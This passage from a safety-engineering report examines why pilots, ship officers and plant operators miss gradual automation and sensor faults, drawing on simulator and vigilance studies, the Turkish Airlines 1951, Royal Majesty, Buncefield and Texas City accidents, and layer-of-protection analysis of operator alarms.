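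In its guidance on autopilots, the FAA asks designers to address the potential for masking. It does not require the autopilot to disconnect whenever conditions degrade its performance, because the autopilot may be helping the crew. In separate guidance for small aircraft, the FAA suggests that pilots consider flying by hand when they can see ice.

### Gradual faults in manual and automatic flight

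Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether people notice faults sooner when they control a system by hand. Flying by hand would seem to help a pilot notice a gradual fault, because she makes every correction herself, and people who controlled a simple tracking task did notice changes faster than people who only watched it. In simulated large jets, however, the people watching noticed some deviations faster, possibly because they had less to do.

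At Delft University of Technology, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propeller engines. They used two faults:

- The left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds, which made the aircraft turn and roll to the left.
- Ice gradually made the elevator less effective, which made the nose rise. If the autopilot was on, it opposed this by moving the control column forward. The column reached its limit after 92 seconds, and the aircraft then began to stall.

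Each pilot encountered both faults once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. The experimenters varied the order and added four other flights, two with different faults and two with none. They told the pilots that the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism and asked them to talk as if to a co-pilot. They measured detection time from the start of the fault until the pilot mentioned that something was wrong.

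| Fault | Control | Average detection time | Range | Pilots who noticed only as the stall began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | 9–39 s | None |
| Engine failure | Manual | 20.8 s | 8–42 s | None |
| Ice | Autopilot | 77.7 s | 52–95 s | 8 of 20 |
| Ice | Manual | 69.8 s | 37–92 s | 2 of 20 |

The autopilot made no measurable difference to how quickly the pilots detected the engine failure, but it changed the cues they used. When flying by hand, 13 of the 20 noticed the aircraft's motion or the need to correct it. With the autopilot on, 13 saw the drop on an engine gauge, and five saw the airspeed fall. The autopilot hid some of the motion but left the pilots more time to look at their instruments.

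Ice produced no obvious change on the displays. With the autopilot on, 12 pilots noticed the column moving, and the other eight noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall. The average difference of eight seconds between manual and automatic flight was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), so the evidence that manual flight helps is weak.

The position of the pilots' hands made a bigger difference. Thirteen pilots rested their hands on the column while the autopilot flew through the ice, and only two of them took until the stall to notice the fault. Six of the seven other pilots took that long. Van den Eijkel's thesis on the same experiment gives median detection times of 69 seconds with hands on the column and 92 seconds without. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more careful.

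This cue exists only if the automation moves the pilot's controls. In some newer aircraft with electronic flight controls, the column or stick stays still when the autopilot steers. If the Seneca had worked that way, the 12 pilots who noticed the ice from the column would have needed another cue.

When flying by hand, two pilots also noticed the ice only at the stall. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these pilots had been correcting the rising nose without realising it. A person can therefore mask a fault much as an autopilot does, by making many small corrections that each seem normal.

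Faults were probably harder to detect in the experiment than in airline flying in some ways and easier in others. The cockpit was unfamiliar, and the lack of a trim indicator made the ice harder to detect. But the flights lasted only 8 to 12 minutes, and the pilots had practised calling out failures. The autopilot did not control the engines or the rudder, so it left more signs of the engine failure than an airliner's automation might. Even so, 40% of the pilots missed the sign they needed, the control column moving all the way forward in front of them, until the stall began.

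### A fault that looked like a normal approach

A fault can also go unnoticed because its effect resembles what the crew wants the aircraft to do. This happened on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 in 2009, when a false reading from the left radio altimeter made the autothrottle cut the engines to idle. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives the sequence of events almost to the second.

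The aircraft was approaching the runway slightly too high, so it had to descend steeply to reach the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway. It also had to slow down. The times below start when the stick shaker activated, which vibrates the control columns to warn of an approaching stall.

| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 84 s before | 2,000 ft | The crew selects a steep descent. The autothrottle enters its landing mode, and the engines go to idle. The speed is about 168 knots. |
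| 71 s before | Not given | A third pilot, who is observing, mentions a radio altimeter failure. The captain confirms it. |
| 61 s before | 1,300 ft | The aircraft reaches the glide path at 169 knots. |
| 37 s before | 900 ft | The crew extends the flaps fully at 158 knots, then selects a landing speed of 144 knots. |
| 24 s before | 750 ft | The speed falls below 144 knots. |
| 0 | 460 ft | The stick shaker starts at about 107 knots. |
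| 9 s after | About 350 ft | The crew selects full thrust, but the aircraft has already stalled. |
| 15 s after | Ground | The flight recorder stops. |

For about a minute, idle thrust was roughly what the crew needed. The thrust levers were where a pilot would expect them while the aircraft was losing height and speed. The Board concluded that reaching the glide path from above had masked the autothrottle's fault.

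That explanation does not cover the last 24 seconds. Once the speed fell below 144 knots, the engines should have been producing more thrust, but the speed kept falling by about 1.5 knots every second. The right autopilot, which had a correct height reading, kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose. This was masking by compensation, because the flight path stayed correct as the speed fell. The rising nose was visible on the displays, and at 126 knots the frame around the airspeed reading changed colour and began to flash. The crew, still working through the landing checklist, did not respond until the control columns shook.

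There had been other signs throughout the approach. The captain's display showed a height of −8 feet, and landing gear warnings sounded when the aircraft was thousands of feet up. Two guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display, and an amber light came on when the crew prepared the speed brakes, the panels that slow the aircraft after landing. According to the Board, the altimeter fault caused these signs, and only the word "RETARD" at the top of both pilots' displays pointed to the thrust. That word normally appears in the last 27 feet of a landing.

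Noticing a failed sensor is useful only if the pilot also knows which functions depend on it. The crew knew about the altimeter fault but could not have known how it would affect the engines. Their manuals did not mention that the autothrottle used the left altimeter. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, and the documentation suggested that his systems took their height from the right altimeter.

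Vreuls and colleagues had tested a similar cue in 1968. At 50 feet, they stopped the autopilot from entering its landing mode, and the only sign was a mode light that did not come on. They concluded that mode displays were inadequate as failure warnings below 200 feet. The crew of flight 1951 had much longer to read their mode display, but the cue they had to notice, a familiar word, was not a warning either.

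### What Boeing expected crews to notice

Boeing had considered this fault five years before the crash. In June 2004 its Safety Review Board discussed two 2003 flights on which the autothrottle had entered its landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet after negative altimeter readings. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem. As far as the Dutch Safety Board could determine, Boeing reasoned that the fault was very unlikely to occur below 500 feet and that the pilots had enough warnings and indications to intervene in time.

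The argument about height assumes that crews notice the fault soon after it begins. On flight 1951, the engines went to idle at 2,000 feet, but the crew did not respond until 460 feet. If a fault can stay masked for more than a minute, the chance that it *begins* below 500 feet is a poor estimate of the chance that pilots will have to deal with it below that height.

Boeing's argument about the warnings has some support. The crews in this aircraft's two earlier episodes, on 23 and 24 February, switched off the autothrottle and landed safely, and so did the crews in four similar cases that the Board learned of after the crash. In those four cases, the aircraft was already on the glide path in a stable approach, so idle thrust would have looked wrong, which gave the crews a much better cue than the crew of flight 1951 had.

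However, six successes are weak evidence. They are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, by the calculation used for drivers in steering tests. The four later crews may also have heard about the crash, since Boeing sent a notice to all 737 operators on 4 March 2009.

Boeing also had an incomplete record of the fault. In 2008, over nearly eight million flight hours, it received only two reports of a false height putting the autothrottle into its landing mode. But it estimated that one of an aircraft's two altimeters had given a false height without a failure warning 456 times that year. Flight data from the aircraft that crashed contained 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them. The crews of 23 and 24 February did not report theirs because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground or it did not recur on the flight home. If a crew corrects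 a fault without reporting it, the manufacturer does not learn how often the fault occurs or how close the crew came to missing it.

If a radio altimeter was known to be broken before departure, pilots were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider extending this rule to failures during flight. Boeing replied that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure that an alert or warning identifies, and this failure triggered neither. Without an alert, the pilots therefore had no procedure for the fault either. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the rule but argued that Boeing should have told pilots about the fault in 2004.

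### Alerts based on the aircraft's behaviour

A system that cannot detect a false reading may still be able to warn the crew about its effects. The FAA's draft policy *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999) proposed a sound and a visual caution before an autopilot reached a dangerous state. Possible triggers included an autopilot near the limit of its authority, an aircraft badly out of trim, unusual bank or pitch, and low speed. In the hypothetical trim system, an out-of-trim alert would end the masking but would not identify the failed sensor.

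One commenter objected that autopilots were already safe and that new alerts could make crews less likely to monitor them. The FAA replied that the alerts were an extra safeguard for a vigilant crew, because pilots sometimes miss even obvious cues. Other commenters said that some of the proposed triggers were conditions that occur in normal flight and would cause nuisance alarms. The FAA agreed that designers had to choose the thresholds carefully. Vreuls and colleagues had described the same trade-off, in which a monitor with a tighter error limit catches more faults but also gives more false alarms.

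The draft suggested a low-speed alert below 1.2 times the stall speed. The aircraft on flight 1951 had a stall speed of about 105 knots with its flaps fully extended, so the alert would have sounded at about 126 knots, when the frame on the display began to flash silently. At the average rate of slowing, the crew would have heard it about 12 seconds before the stick shaker. Simulator tests showed that they could have recovered even at the stick shaker if they had selected full thrust immediately. The FAA's policy was not binding and concerned the certification of autopilots, so it did not require Boeing to add a sound to aircraft already in service. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective.

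Such an alert would have worked on flight 1951 because the airspeed reading was correct. In the invented trim system, a low-speed alert that used the same failed probe would not sound, because the probe would falsely read 280 knots while the aircraft slowed towards the stall.

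## Whether the operator is alert

A cue helps only if the operator is paying attention when it appears. "Inattention" covers several problems with different causes. A *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection over the course of a watch. *Complacency*, in research on automation, means checking a system too little because it has worked well so far, and it can affect an operator who is rested and has just started work. Fatigue and distraction reduce attention regardless of how well the automation has worked, as when the safety driver of an Uber test car looked at a phone before a fatal crash in 2018. The difference matters for design because a rest break will revive a tired pilot but will not make her doubt a trim system that has worked on every flight of her career.

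### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen searched their radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, published in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

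A ship's officer on a four-hour watch may therefore spend most of it at the lower level. Short tests of fault detection miss this. For example, van den Eijkel and colleagues tested pilots with ice and engine faults on simulated flights that lasted only 8 to 12 minutes.

The decline often occurs because people start to want more evidence before they report a signal, and it has little to do with drowsiness. Researchers call this threshold a person's *criterion* and distinguish it from her *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell a signal from the background. As a watch goes on, people often report fewer false signals as well as fewer real ones, which means that their criterion has become stricter. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or fast displays. One explanation for the stricter criterion in *Vigilance and Target Detection* is that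 people learn during the session how rare the signals are. A pilot who has made the same adjustment might see the trim wheel turning for longer than usual and wait for more evidence.

People also detect frequent signals faster and more accurately than rare ones. People who trained with frequent signals do better in later sessions, even if the signals have become rare.

It is less clear how far these results apply to complicated work. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, but people missed signals throughout. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that operators detect faults well at the start of a watch just by showing that they do not get worse during it.

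### Supervising automation that usually works

The volunteer in the clock test was the only detector, whereas an operator who supervises automation has to catch only what the machine misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied this task with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details for 24 adults.

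The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks, and monitored four gauges. The gauges went wrong 16 times in every ten-minute block, and an automatic routine corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the malfunction and press a key.

For half the participants, the routine was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

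The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. People with the changing routine soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among people with the constant one. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

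In the 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues also report that participants detected faults very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, and that changes in reliability then made no difference. Trust in the routine was therefore not enough to cause the misses, and participants also had to have something else to do. Operators usually have other tasks. The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, was working through the landing checklist as the aircraft's speed fell.

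A routine that fails at least twice every ten minutes is a poor model of an aircraft sensor. Molloy and Parasuraman used a more realistic failure rate in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true for a simple task and for a complex task combined with other work, but people who had only the complex task did equally well early and late. Time on watch and competing work can therefore both affect detection within half an hour.

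Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether operators could detect a single failure, this time over three sessions. Even in these experiments, failures are far more frequent than in the case that matters in a hazard analysis. One failure in half an hour is 200,000 times the rate of a sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours.

Putting the automated task in the centre of the screen does not prevent poor monitoring. The early studies put it at the edge, away from the manual tasks in the centre, so its position could have explained the misses. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved it to the centre, and people still monitored it poorly when its reliability was constant.

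### Whether "complacency" is the right word

One objection to the word "complacency" is that it suggests carelessness, when checking the automation rarely may be sensible. An operator has limited attention and should direct it to where things tend to go wrong. If the trim's sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a pilot checks the trim every ten seconds, she makes 36 million checks for every fault she finds. Most of the time she would do better to look at the weather or other aircraft. On this view, calling her complacent requires working out how often she should have checked and showing that she checked less often.

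The experiments do not meet that standard because they measured missed failures and response times, not how often people looked at the gauges. The experimenters in the 1992 study also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so some misses may have come from following instructions.

If people matched their attention to the error rate, those whose routine missed 7 of the 16 malfunctions should have watched it more closely than those whose routine missed 2. But Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in detection between them. Each subgroup had only about six people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the less reliable routine failed about 40 times an hour, which is not rare, and people supervised it poorly anyway.

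A sensible pilot who seldom looks at the trim will miss the fault just as a careless one would, so the dispute over why pilots miss it matters less for a hazard analysis than it seems to. The sensible pilot is the harder problem for the designer, because training might cure carelessness, but a pilot who already divides her attention well can watch the trim more closely only by watching something else less.

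### What happens when the sensor gets better

The share of sensor failures that pilots miss probably depends in part on how often the sensor fails. Analysts usually treat the two as separate facts, one about people and one about the hardware.

Suppose harmless causes, such as gusts, make the trim wheel turn for an unusually long time once every 100 hours. If the sensor fails once every 10,000 hours, about one long turn in 100 is caused by a fault. If it fails once every 100,000 hours, only about one in 1,000 is, so a pilot with the more reliable sensor has more reason to wait and see.

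A pilot who relies on the second sensor will also have had less practice with failures. In a career of 16,000 flight hours, a pilot can expect the first sensor to fail once or twice, but only about one pilot in seven will ever experience a failure of the second.

The table shows what this could do to the safety calculation. The shares missed are invented.

| Sensor fails once in | Share of failures that pilots miss | Actual rate of uncaught failures | Rate calculated by an analyst who assumes 5% |
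|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 5% | Once in 200,000 hours | Once in 200,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 20% | Once in 500,000 hours | Once in 2 million hours |
| 1 million hours | 80% | Once in 1.25 million hours | Once in 20 million hours |

Replacing the first sensor with the second makes failures ten times rarer but uncaught failures only 2.5 times rarer, because pilots who expect fewer failures miss a larger share of them. An analyst who measured the 5% miss rate on the first sensor and kept it for the second would underestimate uncaught failures by a factor of four, and for the third by a factor of 16.

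The better sensor is still worth having. It would be worse overall than the first only if pilots missed more than 50% of its failures. If they had already been missing more than 10% of the first sensor's failures, a tenfold improvement could not make matters worse, because they cannot miss more than 100%. The error is to claim the full benefit of the better hardware while still using the pilots' old miss rate.

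There is good evidence for the direction of this effect but none here for its size. Vigilance experiments support it, since people detect rare signals less well. The 1992 experiment is evidence against it, because detection was equally poor at both constant levels of reliability.

The effect also probably levels off. A pilot who has never met a fault, and knows nobody who has, can hardly expect it less if it becomes ten times rarer, so the last line of the table may be too pessimistic. Alertness probably drops most when a fault that crews see occasionally becomes one they have only read about.

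### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver that had worked well for about three years. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

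The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate from its connector. The receiver then changed to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed.

The receiver chirped for one second, showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small characters, and marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check that mark, because they expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions. For about 33 hours the autopilot followed the planned track using an estimated position that did not account for wind or current, and the ship drifted west-southwest at an average of about half a knot.

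This was a slow fault, and its first cues were weak. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so probably nobody heard the chirp. But the officers plotted the ship's position from that receiver every hour, so they must have read its screen about 30 times without acting on the letters.

They had seen the same letters before, during brief losses of the satellite signal, when the autopilot usually sounded a loud alarm. The NTSB concluded that they had come to rely on the alarm alone. On this voyage the alarm stayed silent because the autopilot compared the receiver's estimate with one based on the same compass and speed log.

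The ship had a second, working source of position in Loran-C, a radio system that used transmitters on land. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since a steady drift would have put the ship about 14 miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

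As the ship approached land, the cues became much stronger:

| Time on 10 June | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the first buoy of the shipping lane. It is probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. | He cannot see it against the setting sun but accepts it as the right one. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the lane cannot normally see. | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing. |
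| 21:45 | The second buoy has not appeared. | The captain asks about it, and the second officer says that he has seen it. |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing. |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves. | The second officer takes over the steering. The ship runs aground five minutes later. |

The second officer later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His radar was set to a six-mile range, and at 12 miles it would have shown Nantucket. A shallow-water alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three.

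The NTSB ruled out fatigue as an explanation. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous evening watch and napped for two more before this one. A vigilance decrement also explains little, because the fault lasted through parts of nine watches, with a fresh officer starting each of the last eight, and the captain visited the bridge regularly.

Trust in a reliable system is a much better explanation. The officers believed that the GPS was better than their other instruments, and the NTSB suggested that its good record may have persuaded them that they didn't need a second source. The moving map also showed them a detailed and convincing picture of a ship on its proper course. An officer could defend ignoring Loran-C in mid-ocean as a sensible use of his time, but ignoring red lights where there should have been none is much harder to defend. Lying to the captain about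 a buoy was not a lapse of attention.

The NTSB also concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would probably have exposed the bridge system's weaknesses, and noted that aerospace practice typically requires one. Such an analysis could have shown that the autopilot needed to compare independent position receivers and check for invalid data, and that the receiver should not have had a dead-reckoning input. The Board wanted manufacturers to analyse the design, and to repeat the analysis once the details of the connected equipment were final if the first one had not covered every variation.

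This is convincing about the equipment, but an analyst could have found the loose cable and still dismissed it. Company rules required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, although they did not say how. An analyst who relied on that rule would have expected the officers to catch a position error growing at half a knot before it reached a mile.

### Remedies for inattention

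Cameras that track a driver's eyes, and alarms that a ship's officer has to reset, test whether the operator is awake and at her post. They are suitable for detecting fatigue and distraction, but they don't measure whether she expects a fault or would recognise one. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer was awake and answering his lookouts, so an attention monitor would probably not have flagged a problem.

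Participants in the gauge experiments were also busy at their screens when they missed the failures. A manufacturer that wants credit for an attention monitor therefore needs to show that people with the monitor catch more faults, not just that they look away less often.

Limits on the length of a watch have a similar weakness. They prevent exhaustion, and the *Royal Majesty*'s officers already worked four hours on and eight off. But if half of the vigilance decrement comes in the first 15 minutes, a watch short enough to prevent it would be impractical. The officer who takes over will also trust the GPS as much as the one who leaves.

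Periodic tasks can help if the operator cannot complete them by copying the automation. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots always agreed with the map and were not an independent check. If the captain had asked them to write down the Loran-C position and its distance from the GPS position, they would have had to notice the difference or invent a number.

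A more ambitious version returns the whole task to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of deciding when to do this, one based on a model and the other on the operator's performance. Both improved monitoring of the automation. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when people took back a task that had been automated. Eighteen young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one automated for the next ten, and then took it back for ten more. Their results did not differ significantly from those of six people who had no automation.

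For the invented trim system, this would mean the pilot sometimes trims by hand. She would stay familiar with how much trim a normal climb needs, which should make a runaway easier to recognise. She would still have to notice a sensor that fails while the automatic function is on.

Inserting test faults makes faults less rare for the operator. The best support for this is the finding that people who train with frequent signals later do better with rare ones. But if a pilot meets one test fault in every 100 hours, and the real sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, she will see about 1,000 tests for every real fault and have good reason to assume that the next one is a test too. The tests help only if she has to respond to each as though it were real. Driving the nose up on a passenger flight would be unacceptable, so she would have to practise in a simulator, where she expects something to go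 wrong.

The makers of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and they proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. After the grounding, the NTSB recommended that the makers build systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to changes in their accuracy.

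## Whether the operator's check is independent of the failed sensor

A person can catch a false reading only with information that doesn't come from the failed sensor. If the pilot's airspeed display and the trim computer share a probe, she gets no independent information by checking the display again. Process plants are useful for studying whether an operator's check is independent, because their engineers quantify the operator's response and have written rules for when they may use that figure.

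### One sensor with three outputs

Suppose a fuel tank has a single level sensor. A controller uses the sensor's reading to close the inlet valve when the tank is 80% full. The same reading feeds the operator's display and sets off a high-level alarm at 90%. During a delivery, the sensor sticks at 60%.

| Driven by the sensor | Normal behaviour as the tank fills | Behaviour with the sensor stuck at 60% |
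|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve | Closes at 80% | Stays open |
| Display | Shows the level rising | Shows 60% |
| High-level alarm | Sounds at 90% | Stays silent |

The valve, the display and the alarm all depend on the same sensor. A sensor fault that leaves the valve open creates the hazard and also disables the display and alarm the operator would use to notice it. Better training would not help her, because she is responding correctly to what she sees. A shared sensor can also set off misleading alerts, as a false angle-of-attack reading did on the 737 MAX.

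The stuck reading does contain one clue, because it has stopped changing. But the operator can recognise this as a fault only if she knows from something other than the level sensor that fuel is still flowing in.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a simple method for estimating how often a particular accident will happen. Guidance on it comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a body that industry sponsors and that is affiliated with the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Companies often use it to decide how reliable an automatic safety system has to be under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants. It has six steps:

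1. Choose one accident and one *initiating event* that could lead to it. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* gives the definition from IEC 61511 and CCPS, a failure or deviation that moves the process towards a hazardous state.
2. Estimate how many times a year the initiating event happens.
3. List the safeguards and keep only the *independent protection layers*. Each must be able to stop the accident alone, whatever caused the hazard and whatever the other safeguards do.
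4. Give each layer a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it.
5. Multiply the numbers.
6. Compare the result with the frequency the company is willing to tolerate, and add or improve a layer if it is too high.

The fifth step is:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Multiplying by the operator's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is correct only if one failure does not change the probability of another. Strictly, the PFD is the probability that she fails *given that the initiating event has happened*. If that event is the failure of the sensor behind her alarm, the probability is close to 1, even if she answers every alarm that sounds.

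### The credit for answering an alarm

In its guidance on control systems, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives 0.1 as the typical operator PFD, the probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. The best achievable figure is 0.01, and only for a company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. The FAA is less cautious, assuming that a crew with a reasonable task never fails. But even HSE's typical figure is well below the failure rate in Beringer and Harris's experiment, in which more than half the pilots failed to recover from a nose-down trim runaway despite a warning light.

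A company that claims better than 0.1 has to treat the whole alarm system, including the operator, as safety equipment. For these alarms HSE repeats conditions from an industry guide, EEMUA 191:

- The alarm is independent of the process control system, so it needs its own sensor.
- It is obvious, easy to tell apart from other alarms, and stays on view for as long as it is active.
- The operator has a written response that is simple and always the same, and has trained in it.
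- The company states the workload and performance it is claiming for the operator, and verifies them.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* similarly sorts alarms by how much they reduce risk. An alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten is a "low integrity" function, though it needs more documentation, training and testing than a general alarm. An alarm that reduces risk by more than a factor of ten counts as a safety instrumented system, and IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of one.

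The operator also needs time. Many companies want at least ten minutes for a simple action at the control desk, while nuclear regulators use 30 minutes.

An operator's 0.1 probability of failure on demand (PFD) is easily mistaken for the PFD of the whole alarm function. HSE describes that function as a chain of a sensor, an alarm, a person and whatever the person operates, such as a valve. If the operator fails one time in ten, and the alarm equipment and the valve each fail one time in 50, the chain works 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 86% of the time, so its PFD is about 0.14. To claim 0.1 for the chain, the company needs an operator who fails less often than one time in ten. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, a 2022 conference presentation, Logerot says that companies commonly claim this credit and asks whether they do enough to ensure a 90% chance of success.

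### A tank overfill calculated twice

Suppose the tank with the stuck sensor also has an automatic high-level switch, which shuts off the inflow when the fuel reaches its own float near the top. The switch's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01. HSE does not let companies claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. A reasonable figure for the sensor is therefore 0.1 failures a year. The company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years. Assume for simplicity that every sensor failure would cause an overflow if nothing stopped it.

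| | Alarm counted as independent | Alarm shares the failed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor sticks | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year |
| Operator does not respond to the high-level alarm | 0.1 | 1 |
| High-level switch fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Overflow | 0.0001 per year | 0.001 per year |
| In other words | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |

Both columns have the same equipment and operator. The left-hand calculation meets the target, but the right-hand one misses it by a factor of ten because the alarm cannot sound when the sensor is stuck. To fix this, the company could give the alarm its own sensor or install a switch that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

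The new sensor would also have to be separate from the high-level switch. If the switch both closed the valves and sounded the alarm, a single failure would disable both, so the analyst could count them as only one safeguard.

If a planner sends too much fuel to a tank with a working sensor, the alarm sounds as an independent layer of protection, and it may be reasonable to assume a 0.1 probability that the operator fails to respond correctly. The same alarm gives no protection when the sensor is stuck, because it relies on that sensor's reading. An analyst who uses 0.1 for every scenario will therefore underestimate the frequency of accidents that begin with a stuck sensor by a factor of ten.

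### Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, was much like this one. It could hold six million litres of petrol. An automatic gauge measured the level and operated three alarms. A separate switch, set at a higher level than the alarms, was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm.

According to *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), the tank began to receive petrol at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the gauge reading went flat while the real level kept rising. The reading stayed below the levels that would have set off the three gauge alarms. The control room staff normally relied on these alarms, so the supervisor had no warning that the tank was close to overflowing.

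The high-level switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor who installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the wrong position after a test, or fall into it, and disable the switch without any sign.

Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a pump, and the vapour exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump. Nobody died, but the explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire lasted five days.

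The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge fault and the overflow. This was ample time to respond by the usual standards for alarms, but no alarm sounded, so they had no reason to act.

The gauge also failed far more often than the one in the worked example. It had stuck 14 times since 31 August, or about once a week, which is roughly 500 times the example's rate of 0.1 a year. The supervisors sometimes noticed and freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. This is evidence that people can detect the fault. But these fixes also let the depot keep running with a bad gauge, because the supervisors did not log every episode and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

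After the explosion, the official investigation board recommended an automatic overfill system for such sites. According to UKOPA (2008), a draft paper from the UK's onshore pipeline operators, this system had to be "physically and electrically separate" from the tank gauging system. An industry task group proposed layers of protection analysis (LOPA) as the common method for deciding how reliable the new systems had to be. UKOPA reports that the Competent Authority found fundamental errors in a sample of companies' completed assessments. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined such studies for HSE. One complaint about the industry's studies was that analysts treated dependencies between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently. Checking for these dependencies should expose problems like the one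 that contributed to the explosion, where alarms shared a stuck gauge.

### Texas City

Nine months before Buncefield, on 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that operators restarting a distillation tower had pumped liquid in for more than three hours without taking any out. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the display with the level that investigators later calculated:

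| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% | 13 feet |
| 11:16 | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

At 13:14 the liquid reached the top and ran into the pipe leading out of the tower. Six minutes later the vapour from the spill exploded.

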